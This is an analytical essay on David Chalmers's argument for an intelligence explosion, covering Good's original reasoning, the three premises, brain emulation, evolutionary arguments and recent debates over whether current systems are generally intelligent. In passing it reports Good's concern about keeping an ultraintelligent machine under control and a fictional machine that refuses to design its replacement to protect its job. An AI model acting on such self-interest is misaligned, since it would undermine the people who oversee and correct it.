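# Chalmers's Argument for an Intelligence Explosion and What Could Defeat It

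## Good's argument and Chalmers's three premises

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines more intelligent than humans design even more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn, so that intelligence quickly rises far beyond the human level. Many writers call it "the singularity". The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Academics paid little attention, and for decades the discussion took place mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside universities.

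The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, had been interested in the idea since he was a graduate student in an AI laboratory in the early 1990s. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) broke Good's argument into premises, defined its terms and listed the conditions that could stop the process even if every premise is true. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published the paper, ran a symposium on it with 26 responses from philosophers, AI researchers and others, followed by a reply from Chalmers. Uziel Awret (2012), the guest editor, writes in his *Introduction* that he and Chalmers agreed at a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson that the lecture Chalmers had given there would suit a symposium.

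### Good's argument

Good's paper is mostly about how brains store meaning and retrieve memories. The argument takes up a single paragraph near the start, and it has these steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far outdo any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
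4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good did not explain why the improvement would continue past the first round, but Chalmers did. Suppose that humans build a machine more intelligent than any human. It would be better than any human at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed it, it could design a machine more intelligent than itself. The next machine could do the same by similar reasoning. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of increasingly intelligent machines.

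Chalmers's quotation of the paragraph stops just before the proviso about docility. The omission leaves the case for an explosion intact, because the proviso concerns only whether humans could then safely stop inventing, but it makes Good look more carefree than he was. Good thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He put its value at a "megakeynes", a million times the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world, which someone had estimated at £100 billion or more. He added that the machine's value could be positive or negative, because it might make the human race redundant.

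Good (1962) had described the route in more detail in an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, and that human forms existed for only about a million of those years. He concluded that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how its own parts fit together and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good wrote that science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science had before.

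Good recognized that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. In the 1965 paper, he recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it fears losing its job. His answer both times was to let the machine improve itself instead, gradually and by adding equipment.

In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By 1965 he claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. Neither prediction came true. Good badly underestimated the difficulty, but this doesn't refute his argument, because none of its steps specifies a date.

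A more serious gap is that Good starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human at everything. In that paragraph he gives no reason to expect that anyone will build one, or that a machine of ordinary human ability would lead to one. He addressed the second point only in passing, in reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, but he offered no support for that figure.

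### The premises and their terms

Chalmers first restated the argument with two premises. There will be AI+; if there is AI+, there will be AI++; therefore there will be AI++. He used the labels in a precise sense:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is artificial intelligence more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

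The threshold for AI is the average person and the threshold for AI+ is the most intelligent person, so a machine with the abilities of a good professor is AI but not AI+. Chalmers fixed the human baseline at present standards. He also counted people with brain implants or other nonbiological cognitive parts as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced person would qualify as AI+. His comparison with a mouse to define superintelligence is imprecise, and Awret uses ants instead, which would raise the threshold considerably. Chalmers kept the mouse when he restated the argument in 2012.

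In the two-premise version, Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++, and the claim that there will be AI+ needs support of its own. Chalmers therefore split that claim in two and added qualifications about time and about interference. This is the version that he defended:

1. **Equivalence premise:** there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. **Extension premise:** if there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters.
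3. **Amplification premise:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters.
4. **Conclusion:** there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Chalmers defended the equivalence premise by appealing to the prospect of emulating a brain and to the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. He defended the extension premise on the grounds that people improve almost every technology soon after they invent it, and the amplification premise with Good's reasoning.

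A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Good's selfish machine would be one, and so would a nuclear war that set technology back. Chalmers avoided defining a defeater as whatever would prevent a singularity, since "there will be a singularity unless something prevents it" is close to trivial.

### Time limits and forecasts

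Chalmers stipulated that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he also counted as "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so. He thought "within years" was a reasonable reading of "soon after", and he knew that some advocates expected the last step to take days. He chose the longer periods because they are easier to defend and still short enough to make the conclusion interesting.

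They also set Chalmers apart from earlier forecasters. Besides Good's date of 2000, he listed the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021 and later disowned the estimate; and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 2005 predicted human-level AI by 2030. If human-level AI were shown to be eighty years away, all of these predictions would be refuted, but the equivalence premise would be unaffected.

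Without the time limits, the conclusion would also say little, as an exchange in the symposium showed. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to be significant because human intelligence is already rising. IQ scores go up by about three points a decade (the "Flynn effect"), culture develops too, and given long enough these trends would reach superintelligence by themselves. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that Hanson had left out the time element. Three points a decade makes 90 points in 300 years, which might bring people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. Hanson's own example of cultural development, a mouse-to-human increase in the intelligence of whole communities, had taken 100,000 years. The reply is a good one, and it depends entirely on the stipulated periods.

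In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within the next three decades, or before about 2040, and he put his credence that it would arrive before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". He thought software was the main bottleneck, because researchers had to find the right algorithms and nobody had come close. He therefore gave little weight to forecasts that extrapolated the growth of computing power. His argument does not use his own estimates, since its limit of centuries leaves room for large errors in either direction.

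### What Chalmers assumed about intelligence

The definitions of AI+ and AI++ make sense only if intelligence can be compared across people, mice and machines. Chalmers assumed "for now" that there is a measure that assigns an intelligence value to any system. He knew that many people deny this, and later in the paper he reformulated the argument so that it does not depend on a single measure of intelligence.

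Chalmers also stipulated that intelligence be judged only by a system's behaviour, meaning its physical outputs, and its dispositions to behave. This sets aside objections associated with the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that a machine could reproduce human behaviour without having a mind or understanding anything. Chalmers disagrees with them, but his argument doesn't depend on who is right, because systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not they understand anything.

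Finally, Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a system does not become more intelligent merely by running faster. By this rule, a simulation of an average person that thinks a thousand times faster than the original is AI but not AI+.

The rule about speed is the least comfortable of the three assumptions because it fits poorly with the stipulation about behaviour. A faster system does behave differently, since it can solve in hours a problem that would take the slower one a year. Chalmers came close to conceding this in 2012. He imagined a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses over five years, and judged that the gap between it and us would be at least as wide as the gap between a human and a dog, if not quite that between a human and a mouse. In the same reply he agreed with the AI researcher Marcus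 Hutter that gains in speed are hard to separate from gains in intelligence, and suggested settling by stipulation which of them counts as "intelligence". The strict rule makes the conclusion harder to reach, so adopting it does not bias the argument in Chalmers's favour. But someone could deny that there will be AI++ in his sense and still expect machines to far outperform humans through speed alone.

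### Three senses of "singularity"

Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, though the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had earlier recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and the approach of "some essential singularity" in human history. People have since used the word in several senses, and Chalmers distinguished three.

In the loose sense, a singularity is any situation in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences, even if no machine designs another.

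In the strict sense, a singularity is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The idea comes from a separate argument, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985 and Yudkowsky condensed in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that human-level machines take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows without limit in the same four years. Chalmers pointed out that physical limits, such as finite energy, rule this out, but he thought it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near those limits.

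Chalmers used "singularity" throughout in its core sense, an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. This does not require infinities or a speed explosion, but the process must repeat. If people built one machine more intelligent than themselves and the process went no further, there would be no singularity in this sense. In 2012 Chalmers admitted to being a little disappointed that the more dramatic picture, with all of human history converging on a single point, had faded from the discussion.

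### Why put it in premises

Chalmers did not claim that his argument was conclusive. He thought that stating it formally would show opponents exactly what they must deny, so that everyone could assess what denying it would commit them to. A parody of Good's argument in Chalmers's 2012 reply shows why a formal statement is useful. At a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher had remarked that the reasoning about designing machines might also apply to teaching people, and Chalmers developed the remark into an argument. He defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody keeps almost all of Good's wording, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion.

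Chalmers examined the parody step by step and found it far from clear that we can produce a superteacher at all, because improving ordinary teacher training may never yield one. It is also unclear that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and limits on the brain's capacity may eventually cause diminishing returns. These doubts correspond to the extension and amplification premises. To reject the parody and keep the original argument, one has to show that designing machines differs from teaching people on those two points.

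Sceptics can also be sorted by which premise they reject. *The Singularity* (2012), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, arranges the possible views on a scale from no AI, through AI and AI+, to a full explosion. Someone who denies the equivalence premise expects no AI. Someone who accepts equivalence but denies extension expects machines that match people but do not surpass the best of them, and someone who denies only amplification expects AI+ but no explosion. The blog's author notes that this last position may differ little from the full explosion in practice, since many of the good and bad consequences would follow from AI+ alone.

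Chalmers reported in 2012 that his plan had partly worked. Some of the strongest sceptics in the symposium addressed his arguments in detail, while others expressed disbelief without really engaging with them.

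## The first premise: would emulating a brain produce human-level AI?

After reading the symposium, Chalmers decided that brain emulation should be the main argument for the equivalence premise. The commentators' doubts had weakened his other argument, which appeals to evolution, but one sound argument is enough to establish the premise.

To emulate a brain, in the sense that Chalmers took from a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

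1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine, before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI, before long.

### What supports each step

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in a lawful way. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Calling the brain a machine in this sense doesn't imply that it works like a computer or follows a program.

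Chalmers gives two reasons to think we will be able to emulate the brain. First, a simulation can in principle track physical processes at the smallest scale as closely as one likes, and doing this for a whole machine would emulate it. Second, researchers keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and there seems to be no limit to their progress.

Showing that a brain could be emulated in principle doesn't show when it will happen. A simulation of every particle in a brain might need more computing power than anyone will ever have. The claim that human-level AI will arrive "before long" therefore depends on the record of progress and on the hope that a much coarser simulation would be good enough.

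Emulating a brain would produce AI almost by definition. An emulation approximately reproduces human behaviour, and AI in Chalmers's sense requires no more than that. The emulation doesn't have to predict what a particular person would say next. Emulation may not lead beyond human-level AI, however, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent.

### Objections from before the singularity debate

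Philosophers had been arguing about machine intelligence for decades before Chalmers wrote, and he sorted their objections by the step that each one attacks.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, which conflicts with the claim that the brain is a machine. He relied on Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has a true sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas held that a human can see that this sentence is true, so no such system can match the human mind. A common reply is that we can see this only if we know the system is consistent, and nobody would know that about a system complicated enough to match a person.

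The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disputed the claim that we will be able to emulate the brain, arguing that no computational machine could reproduce human thinking. Penrose thought the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, and Dreyfus thought human skill does not consist in applying rules to symbols.

Chalmers thinks all of these objections fail, but he points out that he doesn't need to show this, because his argument doesn't require an AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes. Dreyfus allows that the brain may work through processes below the level of symbols, such as those in connectionist networks, and engineers can build those too. Today's AI systems are mostly networks of this general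 kind.

This reply is convincing against Dreyfus, but it has a cost in Penrose's case. If thinking depends on physics that nobody yet understands, then past progress in simulating organs tells us much less about when we could build an artificial brain. The reply also does little against Lucas, unless he too accepts that the brain is mechanical in some broader sense. Otherwise, Chalmers has to rely on flaws in the argument from Gödel's theorem. (Selmer Bringsjord used a related argument about computability in the symposium, mainly against the step to AI++.)

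John Searle and Ned Block attacked the claim that an emulation would be an AI. Searle imagined a person in a room who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces fluent answers without understanding any Chinese. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to some length and looks up the next one. Chalmers sets both cases aside by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. Block's machine is also quite unlike an emulation, which copies the brain's inner workings as well as its outputs. Chalmers holds that a system that duplicates our internal computational structure would duplicate consciousness and understanding too.

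### Why dualism stays open

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain is not a mechanical system, or that something nonmechanical contributes to what it does. This objection fits most naturally with a strong form of Cartesian dualism, the view that some aspects of the mind, such as consciousness, are nonphysical but substantially affect the brain and behaviour.

Nonphysical aspects of the mind would block the argument only if they affected behaviour and could be neither emulated nor created artificially. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for a form that meets these conditions. Even if consciousness helps to cause behaviour, he finds little reason to think we couldn't emulate its role.

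He still did not consider the matter settled, because we know so little about the brain and about consciousness. I think this is fair, though anyone who adopts the objection has to accept the strong claim that neurons sometimes fire, or fail to fire, for reasons that no physical account could give.

### Understanding, bodies and culture

Three sceptics in the symposium argued that intelligence is more than information processing. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield said AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen said it would lack a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn said it would lack culture.

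According to Awret's summary of *The Singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers*, the neuroscientist Greenfield (2012) denies both that the brain is a machine and that we will be able to emulate it. She argues that the brain is non-computational and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. She also criticizes neuron substitution, in which someone replaces a brain's neurons with artificial parts that do the same job. She grants that the scenario is logical and conceptually plausible, but considers it meaningless and unhelpful in reality.

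Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. The argument also works if intelligence is equated with understanding, because emulating a brain gives us reason to expect AI with human-level understanding. This assumes that understanding affects what a system does. If Greenfield means an inner experience that never affects behaviour, her objection is much the same as Searle's, and the stipulation about behaviour answers it.

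The emulation argument does not depend on replacing neurons in a living brain, since researchers could simulate a brain without doing so. But neurons are plastic, meaning that their connections and responses change with experience, so a simulation that captured only how each neuron behaves today would soon go wrong. An emulation must also reproduce how the brain changes, which makes the job harder but not impossible.

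According to Awret, Nunn argues that information depends on its context, which makes it hard to improve on existing definitions of intelligence. This is a problem for anyone who wants a universal scale of intelligence. The equivalence premise doesn't need one, because it only compares a machine with an average person, and we can test both in the same context.

Heylighen made the most substantial of the three objections in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*. According to Awret, he holds that a brain does not simply crunch symbols and is inseparable from its immediate environment. He also thinks that nobody can successfully simulate senses that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years, and that an AI confined to a virtual world would be much less capable.

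Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are crucial to intelligence, "AI can simply build them in". He suggested that engineers could either give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or emulate the brain together with its physical and cultural environment. He accepted that the second option would take more resources than emulating a brain alone.

I think this mostly answers Heylighen on whether AI is possible. A robot can use the real world instead of a simulated one, and cameras and microphones instead of simulated eyes and ears. An emulated adult would also start with much of its culture already in place, since years of upbringing have shaped the connections that the emulation copies. The answer is weakest on the body. A human brain is set up to receive signals from a human body's muscles, gut and hormones, and it isn't clear how well an emulated brain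 would work with a crude replacement. But this is a question of how much engineering is needed. "Simply" understates that work, which weakens the claim that we will be able to emulate a brain before long.

The reply is weaker on speed. Heylighen suggested that AI might be short of values, and that this shortage would act like a limited resource, making intelligence converge instead of explode. Chalmers responded that Heylighen's only reason is that values require a rich environment, which is no problem for an AI that has one. This addresses the shortage, but a rich environment also brings delays. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than we do still has to wait for people and physical experiments to respond. If Heylighen is right that intelligence grows out of such interaction, these delays would slow the progress described in the later steps of Chalmers's argument but would not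 affect the equivalence premise.

### Complexity and the three centuries

The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky argued that the brain may be too complex for us to emulate any time soon. Awret reports that Plotnitsky also denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. An emulation only has to reproduce behaviour approximately, so such a limit would matter little unless intelligent behaviour depended on physical details too fine for any simulation to capture.

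On complexity, Chalmers replied that he had chosen a limit of centuries with such difficulties in mind, and he gave a rough timetable:

- By the end of this century, we will probably be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well.
- Another century should be more than enough for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture.
- A third century would cover the body and its interactions with the environment.

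That comes to about 2300. Chalmers called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science. The timetable is cautious in one way, since it schedules the three jobs one after another although researchers could work on them at the same time. But he gives no argument that each job can be done in a century, so the timetable won't persuade someone who thinks the brain is so complex that the work will take a thousand years. Chalmers was a little sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that emulation may be possible within decades.

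So far, his caution looks right. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but by 2025 no simulation had reproduced the worm's full range of behaviour. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's entire brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple rule, and the simulation correctly predicted neurons that respond to sugar and neurons that drive feeding. In April 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, along with recordings of activity from about 75,000 neurons.

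These results are impressive, but a wiring diagram is not an emulation because it doesn't show how each neuron responds to its inputs, how chemical signals spread outside the connections, or how the connections change with experience. The simulated fly brain does not learn, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. All this counts against Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2030 insofar as it relied, as Chalmers noted, on an estimate of when we could emulate an entire brain. It doesn't count against simulating cells well by 2100 or emulating a brain within centuries.

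### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith went further than Plotnitsky in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that no amount of time would be enough. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. AI applies mathematics to model the functions of the human brain.
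2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model complex systems in a way that predicts their behaviour.
5. So no machine can have intelligence equal to or greater than a human's, and there can be no singularity.

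Landgrebe and Smith's argument depends mostly on its fourth step. They say that modeling a complex system by averaging over space and time loses information, and that what the system does next depends on more than its last one or two states. They conclude that no predictive model can fit the data these systems produce.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who taught at the same university as Smith, makes several replies. The first is that Landgrebe and Smith rule out only the mathematics we have. They write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any "known type" of model, but they never show that other types are impossible. He adds that the specialists on complex systems whom they cite hold that such systems are algorithmic and that we can understand them. I find the appeal to unknown mathematics weak on its own. It shows that Landgrebe and Smith have not proved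 an impossibility, but the chance that someone may invent new mathematics gives us no reason to expect AI within centuries.

Rapaport's better reply is that AI does not need perfect models. Landgrebe and Smith say that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine meant to replace humans in complex tasks, but humans don't make exact predictions either. His example is driving, where Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof provides. A self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

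The same point protects Chalmers's version of the emulation argument. Weather models cannot predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month, but they still produce realistic weather. An emulated brain could likewise diverge from the person it copied and still behave like a person. For their objection to work, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the errors destroy intelligence, which is a much stronger claim than that the errors make a brain unpredictable.

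Language is a useful test because Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of it as both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They say that machines cannot learn it statistically because there is no distribution from which to sample adequate training material. But language models trained on samples of text now hold long, fluent conversations. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that fluency falls short of mastery, but the gap is much narrower than one would expect from their argument.

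Rapaport also rejects the claim that emulation is the only route. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour, which means producing the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means producing them in the same way, perhaps with the same algorithm. Most AI researchers want only to simulate. Human intelligence also covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it. This reply supports the equivalence premise but not the emulation argument. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that nobody can emulate a brain, Chalmers would still need another reason to expect AI.

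## The first premise: the argument from evolution, and the route AI took

Chalmers's other argument for the equivalence premise starts from the fact that nature has already produced human-level intelligence. Chalmers set it out like this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI, before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI, before long.

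Evolution produced the human brain through variation and selection, without intelligence or foresight. People can plan and experiment, so in principle they should be able to reach the same level of intelligence much faster. Evolution took billions of years, and Chalmers's conclusion requires people to do it within centuries, but he did not estimate the speed-up.

### Adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously"

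Someone can accept that evolution produced intelligence and still doubt that we can do the same. Evolution may have had help from a higher intelligence, relied on processes that no machine can reproduce, or needed enormous luck or a history too complex to copy.

Chalmers therefore inserted the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" after "human-level intelligence" wherever he describes what evolution produced. This makes the step from evolution to engineering easier to accept, because it claims only that we can match what a mechanical process did without miracles. Anyone who believes that divine help, nonmechanical processes or extraordinary luck played a part now has to deny the historical claim that evolution produced intelligence in this way, instead of denying the step to engineering.

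The addition answers none of these objections, but it turns them into objections to a historical claim, which evidence from biology can bear on. The exception is the worry about complexity, which Plotnitsky raised in the symposium, because a history can be entirely mechanical and still be too intricate to imitate. The objection about luck does apply to the historical claim, and it causes the most trouble because it is surprisingly hard to tell from Earth's history whether evolution was lucky.

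### Why our own existence proves little

Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this problem for the symposium in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They contrasted two possibilities. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there is a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce something like us. If it is hard, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces intelligence.

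In both cases, every civilization that looks into its past will find that evolution succeeded on its planet. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence reaches only observers for whom things turned out a certain way. In the same way, interviewing only lottery winners tells you nothing about the odds of winning.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom compared the two leading approaches. Under the **self-sampling assumption**, observers reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, which might be all humans or all intelligent beings. Those who add the **self-indication assumption** also treat their own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

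An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a million planets have life. On the easy hypothesis, intelligent beings evolve on 1,000 of them, and on the hard hypothesis, on only one. Every planet with intelligent beings has the same number of them, and each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2. We then take into account that intelligence evolved on our own planet.

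- **Self-sampling only.** Every intelligent being lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so a random member of the class is certain to observe this on either hypothesis. The odds are (1/2 × 1) to (1/2 × 1), and the easy hypothesis stays at 50 per cent.
- **With self-indication.** We also multiply each probability by the number of beings in our situation, which is 1,000 times larger on the easy hypothesis. The odds are (1/2 × 1,000) to (1/2 × 1), and the easy hypothesis rises to 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent.

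Self-indication therefore rescues the evolutionary argument, but almost regardless of the biological evidence. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, even if the evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not that hard. They note that the assumption has other strange consequences, such as requiring anyone who gives any probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Anyone who rejects self-indication for this reason needs other evidence that evolution wasn't lucky.

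Raw computing power doesn't get around the problem either. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems within one year would take 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The most powerful supercomputer then ran at 10<sup>16</sup>, and they calculated that even another century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since most natural selection acted on things like immune systems, but nobody knows whether that would cut the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or 25. And if intelligence was unlikely to evolve, they would have to simulate a vast number of planets to get one success.

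### What octopuses add

Selection effects guarantee only that intelligence evolved in the line that led to us, so the existence of clever animals elsewhere on the tree of life is informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and elephants also show impressive intelligence.

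Suppose, in the same example, that a second line of clever animals evolves on 90 per cent of inhabited planets if evolution is easy and on 9 per cent if it is hard. Finding octopuses on Earth then multiplies the odds that evolution is easy by ten. This biological evidence raises the confidence of someone who uses only self-sampling from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

This evidence doesn't rule out that nervous systems needed a great deal of luck to evolve, because they evolved only once, before these lines separated. Octopus brains may also work in a way that doesn't scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program doesn't turn into a general reasoner. In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the step up from a chimpanzee or crow is hard, or the common ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible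 brain. The absence of a second human-level species doesn't settle the question, since the first to evolve may prevent others from evolving.

The timing of evolution gives some evidence about how hard the step from apes to humans was. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear on a planet that will be habitable for roughly 5.5 billion. He took this as a sign of luck, because if intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. But the same figures limit how many very improbable, or "hard", steps there can have been. When several hard steps all happen in time, they tend to be spread across the whole available period, with a similar gap at the end. Earth has about a billion years left, which is too long a gap for there to have been many. Hanson calculated that, with seven hard steps, only 21 per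 cent of the planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom inferred that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our line separated from that of the chimpanzees.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects do not cripple the evolutionary argument, which gets strong support from self-indication and perhaps moderate support without it. Chalmers largely agreed. He was fairly sympathetic to self-indication and accepted that octopuses are evidence which selection effects don't undercut. To the worry about complexity, he replied that artificial evolution need not repeat the history of life, because any similar process that ends in intelligence would do. Still, these two worries were his reason for putting emulation first. That order seems right, because an emulation copies a brain that already exists,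 however lucky evolution was to produce it.

### The route AI took

In 2010 Chalmers listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possible routes to AI, without claiming to know how it would arrive. He described machine learning as creating an initial system and a learning algorithm that leads to AI when exposed to the right environment. He doubted that direct programming would succeed but did not rule out the others.

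Machine learning has gone furthest by far. Engineers choose a neural network's structure and a training procedure, and the training then sets the strengths of the connections. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote of the company's latest model that "AI is grown, more than designed", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. In 1956 the founders of AI expected researchers to describe the features of human thought precisely and then build them into machines. It turned out that nobody had to understand human thinking first, a point the writer Robert Wright made to the political scientist Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*.

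Wright and Mounk also discuss why training a large language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. If so, the success of training lends some support to the idea behind the evolutionary argument, since a process with no understanding produced abilities that nobody designed. But language models learn from text written by humans, whose intelligence had already evolved, so their success is poor evidence that evolution would produce intelligence again from scratch.

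The history is also evidence against Chalmers's 2010 judgement that the main bottleneck was software, not hardware. He gave a different account on MS NOW's *The AI End Game* (2026), an episode of Chris Hayes's podcast. According to the transcript by ry (2026), *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*, he said the network behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition had much the same basic architecture as earlier ones, and the big difference was computing power. Later systems did use new training methods as well, but in 2010 he seems to have underestimated how much old ideas could achieve on faster machines.

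### Do the systems of late 2026 count as AI?

If some existing system is already at least as intelligent as an average human, the equivalence premise is true whether or not the arguments from emulation and evolution succeed.

Chalmers has come close to saying that this has happened. In a lecture at Lehigh University in February 2026, he said that human intelligence had been the only case of "serious intelligence" and that AI was now providing a new one (Randall, 2026, *David Chalmers delivers 40th Selfridge Lecture*). On the podcast in June, he said that AI systems are already at least as good as an average human at "all kinds of things", including mathematics, coding, writing and even philosophy, though perhaps not yet as good as the very best humans. As a student he had thought that human-level AI might take a hundred years, and he said that the field had moved much faster than he expected.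 He did not say that AI had met his 2010 definition overall.

Four scholars, including the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, went further in a commentary in *Nature*. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that by reasonable standards we already have generally intelligent artificial systems. Johnson, writing for the University of California, cites alongside their view a March 2025 test in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. On the podcast, Chalmers said such tests last five minutes and use judges recruited online, and he expected an expert with two hours to notice the difference. The four scholars also set a lower threshold than Chalmers does. They count children as generally intelligent, so a system could meet their standard and still fall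 short of an average adult.

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on this model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, but Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he offered no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra had improved in areas such as programming, but that there was no evidence of the general ability that conventional definitions require.

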